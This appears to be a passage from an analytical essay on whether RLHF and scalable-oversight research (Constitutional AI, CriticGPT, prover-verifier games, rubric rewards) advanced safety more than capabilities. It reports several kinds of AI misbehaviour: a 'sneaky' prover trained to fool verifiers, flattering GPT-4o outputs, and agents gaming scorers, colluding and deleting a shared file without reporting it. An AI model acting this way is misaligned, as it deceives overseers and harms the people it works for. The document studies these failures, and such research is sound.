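The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of the human labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, and picks an answer. One principle is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

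The feedback model supplies a probability as well as a choice. If it gives the label "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" a probability of 0.10, the target for the reward model is

$$p_A = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75$$

The reward model matches this target when it scores A about 1.1 points above B, since $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$. If the label were only "A is better", training would keep pushing the two scores apart, even when the two responses were nearly equal. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with such labels. When they had the feedback model reason in writing first, it became nearly certain about every pair, and they had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses.

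The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still made 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human labelling.

The method has two benefits that people often conflate. First, it makes labels cheaper. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a principle and have the feedback model label everything again without hiring anyone, which is useful whatever the developer wants the model to do. Second, anyone can read the 16 written principles and object to one, which isn't possible when the policy is implicit in tens of thousands of human comparisons.

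Either benefit is possible without the other, since a company could give its principles to human labellers, or ask a model which of two answers is better without giving it any principles. Explicit principles make training only partly transparent, because the reward depends on how the feedback model applies them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. They had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should write future ones.

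The researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers and measured how often various models picked the answer the researchers considered better. Large language models that reasoned in writing came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is a reason to replace labellers with a cheaper model, but it does not show that the model detected any harm that attentive people would have overlooked. The self-critiques in the first stage were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models produced about equally harmless revisions without them.

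Crowd workers found the finished assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harmlessness. It also rarely dodged a question. But Anthropic had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. It had collected the other models' training labels earlier, without that instruction, and those labels had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the assistant's advantage may therefore come from the new instruction. After too much training, the assistant also added stock phrases to its answers, telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This flaw is typical of training against a learned reward.

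### Helping people find flaws

Oversight researchers at OpenAI tried to improve human judges instead of replacing them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on human-written criticisms of summaries. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game, which a labeller can confirm by reading the end of the story. The approach depends on criticisms being easier to check than to come up with.

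Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Labellers with the model's help found that flaw 50% more often. This is good evidence that the model caught errors people missed, because the flaws didn't depend on the labellers' judgment.

The same skill could improve a product without a human judge. The larger models wrote better summaries when they revised them using their own critiques than when they revised them without a critique, provided the researchers selected good critiques first. The smallest models did not improve.

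Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model could detect but did not explain. They trained each model to judge whether an answer had flaws and to write critiques. A model that correctly judges an answer to be flawed but cannot point to the flaw gives a human judge little to check. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them closed as models grew. If it persists, a powerful model could produce work containing flaws that it can detect but its overseers cannot, which scalable oversight is meant to prevent.

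Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critique model from the GPT-4 family. To get reliable training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that merely sounded expert. Critics trained without inserted bugs were much worse.

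The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and contractors who did not know the source of a critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews and patchy knowledge of particular software libraries. They accept that some people could outperform the model, but reviewers typical of those who trained ChatGPT are the right comparison for this purpose.

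CriticGPT also invented flaws and complained about trivial ones, far more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$S(c) = r(c) + \lambda\,h(c)$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $h(c)$ is the number of passages the critique highlights as faulty, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two highlights scores 1.0 and one with four highlights scores 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.5, which puts the longer one first. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

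When contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% as similarly poor. CriticGPT was evidently finding real errors in the training data, although some reviewers may have deferred to it.

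CriticGPT therefore passes the test, but only on short programs and with a high rate of false alarms. Its effect on capabilities is less certain. McAleese and colleagues distinguished their goal, helping a human judge, from self-correction, in which a model uses critiques to improve its own answers. But the judge's ratings would go back into training ChatGPT, and they chose code partly because it was one of the most economically important uses. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, but did not train any to check because of the cost. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases and make the training worse.

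### Solutions that are easy to check

OpenAI's researchers also tried changing the work that people have to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether solutions were correct.

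To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiments it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role a wrong solution that does the same. Each round begins by training a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions, including some from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it with the reward

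$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

$V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions. A correct solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. If a correct solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover would get a reward of 0.8 and the sneaky prover would get −0.8. If a correct solution scores below average, both provers would get −1. The helpful prover therefore has to write correct solutions that a much weaker model can follow.

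Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of the game, with no limits on what a prover can compute, a stable outcome exists exactly when the verifier can both accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution, whichever prover offers it. Real models only approximate this. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate while its solutions stayed coherent. Contractors also became better at judging those solutions, which surprised the researchers because no human had taken part in the game.

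After training, the helpful prover's solutions were as readable as before and considerably more accurate, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax", a kind of alignment tax. They suggest that it might shrink if one model solved the problem without having to make its solution readable, and a second turned that solution into a readable proof.

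The verifier learns from an answer key rather than from people's ratings. It improves oversight by making the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge, rather than by finding errors for them. The sneaky prover shows the danger of the same training. Its mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also requires problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one fairly easy set. Because the method reduces accuracy, critics would find it hard to portray as capabilities research under another name, and a company competing on test scores would have little reason to use it.

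### The "universal verifier"

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of six problems with proofs in ordinary language. Soon afterwards The Information published *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* (2025), based partly on unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates answers, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing, and had also used it in the olympiad model. Because the reporting was about GPT-5, it suggested that the verifier had helped train that model too.

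If OpenAI's universal verifier came from the prover–verifier paper, safety research would have led directly to a major advance in capabilities. The names are similar, and a forum user called proverestimator suggested that the verifier might resemble both OpenAI's prover–verifier games and prover–estimator debate, a related oversight proposal. The user also noted that the debate method examines only the claims that look doubtful, while OpenAI's verifier seemed to check every step.

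The link between the 2024 prover–verifier paper and the olympiad work is unproven. The Decoder does not mention the paper, and neither do the olympiad researchers, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, in two interviews about their work. None of the three co-wrote it. In the interviews, they describe a general method of reinforcement learning for "hard-to-verify tasks". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown credits the technique mostly to Wei, who says the ideas began to come together about six months earlier.

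The technical details don't fit well either. Kirchner and colleagues needed a known final answer to every training problem, whereas an olympiad proof is judged on its reasoning. Their method was meant to make solutions readable, but Wei called the style of the olympiad proofs "a little atrocious" and said the team had not worked hard on readability. OpenAI could have adapted the game to proofs and dropped the readability goal, or the earlier work could have influenced colleagues informally, but these accounts contain no evidence of either. The team also would not have needed the paper to think of using one model to grade another, since the idea is common.

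The claim about GPT-5 is weaker still. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu listed the ability "to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's main contributions. She said of this work, "It's not in GPT‑5", and that OpenAI hoped to build it into later models. This is the most direct statement on record from someone who worked on the project, and it contradicts the idea that GPT-5 and the olympiad model shared the new technique. GPT-5 may still have learned from another model judge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports improvements in writing and health, where a judge of open-ended answers would be useful.

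OpenAI has not published the verifier's design or error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it catches errors that people miss. The olympiad proofs would be a good test. Brown and Hsu told Sequoia Capital that they could not grade the proofs themselves, and OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark each one. If the verifier found errors those medallists had overlooked, it would be an advance in oversight. Even if it only matched them, it would be very useful for training, because a company cannot have medallists mark every proof a model writes. DeepSeekMath-V2 later showed publicly that a model trained to judge proofs could support gold-medal performance.

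### Rubrics as rewards

Companies that sell training data have their own reason to want model judges. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, turned each question's marking scheme into a reward. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A cheaper model then marks the trained model's answers against the rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

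$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $k$ is the number of criteria. The score $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to the reward used to train reasoning models on mathematics.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues weight each criterion in these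 categories at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer uses the formula, takes the patient's data into account and makes the optional remark about his condition, but fails everything else because it recommends the full 780. It meets criteria worth 2.0, so it earns a reward of 0.38 for sound working even though the dose it recommends is risky.

In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, rather than using fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that rated answers without a rubric.

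A further experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 conversations held back for the purpose.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

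Most of the improvement over a bare rating came from giving the judge a reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer beat the judge that had one by only 0.3 points. HealthBench also favours the method somewhat, because it is marked with rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a trained model could gain points by learning what that judge scores highly. There was still a smaller gain, of up to 7%, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam where suiting a judge's scoring helps much less.

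Part of the study resembles a planted-error test. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and checked whether judges scored the approved ones higher. Rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size, and small judges improved most. But the test compared only models with and without rubrics. No physician tried to spot the altered answers, so the study can't show that the judges caught anything physicians would miss. It does show that models can save people the work of writing rubrics, since model-written rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones for training, provided that good reference answers were available. The rubrics also share the second benefit of Constitutional AI, because a doctor can read the criteria for the bicarbonate question and object to one.

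The researchers present their work as a way to extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of task and do not cite Constitutional AI or CriticGPT. This is some evidence that product research would have developed model judges anyway, but it is weak because by 2025 using a language model as a judge was common practice and nobody needed to cite its early examples.

Later systems combine rubrics with answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one from the same year that trains on automatic checks for problems with definite answers and on rubric scores for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Another 2026 method in the survey uses rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty steps that lead to a right answer. Such a rubric could mark down the solution in which a day contains two days. Human labellers can catch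 that kind of mistake too, so the advantage of using a rubric is that it costs less.

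## What feedback and oversight research did for safety

The last premise of the charge is that feedback research made AI only a little safer. The research could have helped by making current models behave better, by providing parts of methods that might control more powerful systems, or by showing how this kind of training goes wrong. People who argue about RLHF often have different benefits in mind. A model's refusal to help hack a neighbour's wifi will matter to someone who worries about what chatbots tell the public, but it may hardly matter to someone who fears that a far more capable system will deceive its developers.

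How much credit feedback research deserves for safety depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes an optimistic scenario in which RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, an intermediate one in which preventing catastrophe takes substantial scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can control a system more capable than people. Feedback training would have solved most of the problem in the first scenario and none of it in the last. The company also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so the good behavior of current models is weak evidence about which scenario is real.

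### Parts for later methods

Christiano worked on RLHF mainly because of what might come after it. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model on those judgements. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to took no interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway, an objection that a working version would remove.

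He also argued that harder methods rely on the same techniques. In debate, and in Leike and colleagues' scheme, where trained assistants help people judge difficult tasks, a model still learns from an overseer whose time is expensive. Researchers who have made the simple version work can better judge which complicated plans are feasible. He thought an alignment community that avoided everything useful to industry would have little engineering experience when the need arose.

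Anthropic makes the same case from its own research. It said its work on Constitutional AI, AI-written tests, debate and automated red-teaming (using models to provoke bad behaviour in other models) "would not have been possible without prior work on RLHF". It added that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that developers may invest more in alignment once they see that it makes models more valuable. Anthropic sells a model trained this way, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

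"Not possible" is a strong claim, and the oversight projects described earlier support it only in part.

| Later work | How researchers trained the model | Parts shared with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Started from an RLHF model, then used a reward model and reinforcement learning on AI comparisons | Nearly all |
| CriticGPT | RLHF on contractors' rankings of critiques | All |
| Critiques of summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Imitation of criticisms that people wrote | None |
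| Step-by-step verifiers (Lightman and colleagues) | A reward model that learned from human labels | The reward model |
| Prover–verifier games (Kirchner and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning against a verifier that learned from an answer key | Reinforcement learning against a learned score |

Constitutional AI and CriticGPT clearly build on RLHF. CriticGPT would have had little purpose without it, since it was designed to improve the ratings used in feedback training. The work on summaries, however, needed only imitation learning, and it produced some of the best evidence that a model can help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

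Even the methods that descend directly from RLHF did not need it to exist as early as 2017, because for several years no models were large enough for those methods to work. If others would have built RLHF anyway, as Christiano believed, safety researchers contributed only a head start. He admits that the head start helped less than he had hoped because debate and similar methods needed much larger models than he had expected. Anthropic likewise says that Constitutional AI and debate can only work on large models.

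Human feedback research has also been less useful as a foundation for scalable oversight than its developers hoped, since there is still no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at leading laboratories. Christiano accepts that if training on human evaluations turned out to be impractical, most of RLHF's benefits would not be real, which would be a powerful argument against it, but he does not believe that it is impractical. He points out that most arguments that the approach will fail apply to systems beyond human level and do not establish how far beyond. He considers it an open empirical question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures.

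### Learning how the training fails

Researchers can predict a method's failures, but Christiano thought they would learn much more by building it. It is also easier to interest other people in a failure that somebody has seen. OpenAI's video of a robot gripper that only seemed to grasp an object showed how a model could mislead human judges. Stiennon and colleagues later trained summarisers harder and harder against a fixed reward model. The predicted scores kept rising, but people's opinion of the summaries improved at first and then got worse. By March 2023, Anthropic listed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a stated desire for power among the ways models already departed from their creators' intentions.

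*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described reward hacking in 2016, before modern RLHF, and reasoning models would later have shown it even without human feedback. So the research revealed these failures sooner and in more detail, but it is hard to argue that any of them would otherwise have stayed hidden. Still, the knowledge applies to other kinds of training, because a model can learn to exploit an automatic test much as the gripper learned to fool its human judges.

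Casper and colleagues' 2023 catalogue of RLHF's limits is itself a product of this experience, and critics can also read it as a list of what the method failed to deliver. It sorts the problems by whether they come from the human feedback, the reward model or the trained model. It also separates problems that developers could fix while still using RLHF from more fundamental ones that call for some other method. The fundamental problems include these:

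- People cannot judge performance well on difficult tasks, and a model can mislead them.
- One reward function cannot represent the values of a diverse society.
- A model that optimises an imperfect reward hard enough will exploit the imperfections.
- A model can behave badly after release even if every reward in training was correct.

Casper and colleagues recommended that developers treat RLHF as one safeguard among several, rather than abandon it, and disclose more about how they used it. Some later work responds to items on the list. Critique models help with difficult tasks, and written principles at least let people see whose values a developer chose. None of the research on critics, rubrics or verifiers addresses the last item, which matters most to people worried about catastrophe. Better judgement during training does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in situations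 that training never covered.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model openly sycophantic. The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) traces such behaviour to training on human ratings, because people rate agreement and praise highly. It cites 2023 research in which Anthropic found sycophancy in five leading assistants from different companies.

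OpenAI explained afterwards that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish a formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has a fifth of the main reward's weight, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.88. If it has three fifths, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.24 to 1.12.

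The episode supports the critics in one respect, because knowing how training fails improves safety only if developers act on it. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years, yet OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other tests looked good and the company released the model.

However, this episode is poor evidence that human feedback can only make models flatter people. OpenAI said that one reward signal had restrained the flattery that another encouraged. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, often about themselves, whereas a trained labeller follows instructions and rates a stranger's conversation. OpenAI also noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days. That was easy because anyone who reads the answers can see flattery,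 but reading them would not reveal the failures that worry Christiano's critics.

### How often agents cheat now

By late 2026 models increasingly worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and so have many more chances to exploit a flawed measure of success. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and averages results across 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one result, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

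| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large for any plausible error to explain, so developers evidently can build agents that cheat much less.

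The tracker can't show that feedback training is why some companies' agents cheat less than others'. Every company in the table almost certainly trains on human or AI preferences in some form, including those whose agents cheat half the time. The difference could come from better reward models, training tasks with fewer loopholes, data about honest behaviour or something else that the companies have not published. To tell whether feedback training is responsible, someone would have to test the same model before and after that stage.

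Greater capability does not seem to be the explanation either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, models' tendency to cheat was unrelated to their capability, and the researchers suspected that developers' training and alignment techniques were the cause. If they are right, the problem will not disappear as models improve, which makes research on it more valuable, but some of this research will go into repairing damage that training did. Faisal mentions an August finding from Anthropic that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

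A low cheating rate for one agent may also be a poor predictor of the rate in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents have behaved similarly outside these experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer.

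### Repairs by automated researchers

A more direct test of the foundations argument is to see which methods researchers use to fix a particular fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

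For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 of the gap on three benchmarks has an average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, and a method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark gets zero. This discouraged the agents from tuning a model to a single test. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

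For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Experienced safety researchers, 28 in total, had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those seven the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the best of about 150 noisy scores will somewhat overstate how good the method is.

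The agents' choices give the foundations argument mixed support. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, which learns from comparisons as RLHF does. For jailbreaks and for models that hide their uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation when it worked better. But for sycophancy, the best-known side effect of human feedback, 98% of the methods trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. These percentages partly reflect each method's popularity, since Chen and colleagues found that the agents followed whichever method dominated the published literature on each failure.

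Almost none of this depended on new human judgements. Most methods built their training data from the small model's own outputs and labelled it with simple rules. The agents used the idea of learning from comparisons, but without people to make the comparisons.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early copy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The copy had received some supervised alignment training but little of Anthropic's later alignment training. After about 60 hours, training on some 2,400 examples made from templates and public datasets had brought its score in a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. In 2023, Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Visible faults now seem easy to reduce, at least for a company that already has a model as good as Sonnet 5 to do the work. Chen and colleagues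 caution that they measured only these ten failures and did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may be the source of much of the cheating.

### Judging safety research

Chen and colleagues could let agents search for fixes because benchmarks showed whether a fix worked. Much safety research has no such test. Nobody can look up whether a plan for detecting deception in future systems is good, and researchers wanted scalable oversight for this kind of work.

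In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other and the raters were highly confident.

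The best model in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Human researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. A LessWrong reader objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion, which may explain why all the scores are low.

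The human figures matter more for feedback training than the model's. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels would learn mostly noise. The programme of Leike and colleagues relied on evaluation being the easy part, but here it is hard even for specialists. Discussion and the filter together raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues measured this against the other pair of researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion, so the gain does not come only from two people persuading each other. The experts could still agree and be wrong. *TASTE* tests neither RLHF nor debate, but it shows how little reliable human judgement is available on the questions that feedback research was ultimately meant to help with.

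### Compared with what?

How much RLHF improved safety depends on what developers would have done without it. Each side of the debate has to assume the same alternative to estimate both the harm and the benefit.

Compared with imitation alone, RLHF's clearest benefit is probably that it makes rare, disgraceful answers like Sydney's less common. But a model that only imitates has no reward model to exploit and is less likely to learn flattery, so some safety researchers think RLHF is more dangerous. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models and suspected that the differences were small, but he was uncertain and wanted experiments.

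Companies might instead have tried other fixes, such as filters, careful prompts and hand-written rules. Christiano expected them to try a great many of these before leaving visible problems alone, and the 2,400 examples for Opus 4.8 suggest that fixes that take little effort can achieve a lot. In that case, RLHF did little to improve the behaviour of released models or to speed up their release. It would still have a research advantage over these separate fixes, because a general method for learning from judgements can use better judges as they become available.

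The critics' case is strongest if the alternative was slower deployment. An unreleased chatbot can't insult the public, so making it polite enough to release doesn't improve safety. Some critics add that RLHF only hides the problems that would otherwise have prevented its release. A delay would have preserved the research benefits. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, and had published Constitutional AI by the end of that year. But internal testing can miss problems that users find quickly. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's own tests, and the public noticed the flattery within a few days of its release.

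## Measuring whether a technique helps safety more than capabilities

A technique such as RLHF can make a model both safer and more useful, so a higher safety score alone doesn't show whether the technique helped safety more than capabilities. Researchers who try to measure this start from the idea of differential progress, which means improving safety more than capability growth alone would have.

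The idea comes from writing about dangerous technology in general. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can influence which technologies arrive first, for example by promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear and delaying biological weapons. He also counted superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because it might help with the other dangers. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommended that governments and research funders try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and named AI as a field where this looked promising. The working paper gives low-emission technologies as an existing example, since society already promotes them over others to reduce a risk.

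### The plane of safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to individual AI research projects. They plot models on a plane, with general capabilities on one axis and safety on the other. Suppose models B and C both score higher than model A on a safety test, but B is no more capable than A, while C is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika count only B as a clear improvement, because C's extra capability could make it either more careful or more destructive.

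They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it improves indicators of general capabilities, such as scores on Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they get more accurate, so a new method has to detect anomalies better than the classifier's accuracy would predict, and some methods do.

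A researcher can meet this demand by improving safety more than the extra capability would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest a stricter standard for cautious researchers, which is to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field supply the capabilities, since that work isn't neglected. They also doubt that a well-meaning laboratory could keep a lead over the whole field, or that keeping it would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

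By the stricter standard, training on people's preferences looks bad because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika say RLHF uses "task preferences", such as which of two summaries or programs a person likes better. They would rather train models on values that do not depend on the task, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure.

In a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author similarly recommended work on honesty over truthfulness. Making a model more truthful means making it right about the world more often, which is ordinary capabilities research, while honesty only requires that its statements match its beliefs. They saw some risk in honesty research too, because a method for detecting lies might uncover knowledge hidden in a model and so make the model more useful.

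The incentive in the argument about task preferences is real, but it may have little effect on what a model can do. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, which should have risen if rewarding competence had made the model much smarter.

### How *Safetywashing* scored the benchmarks

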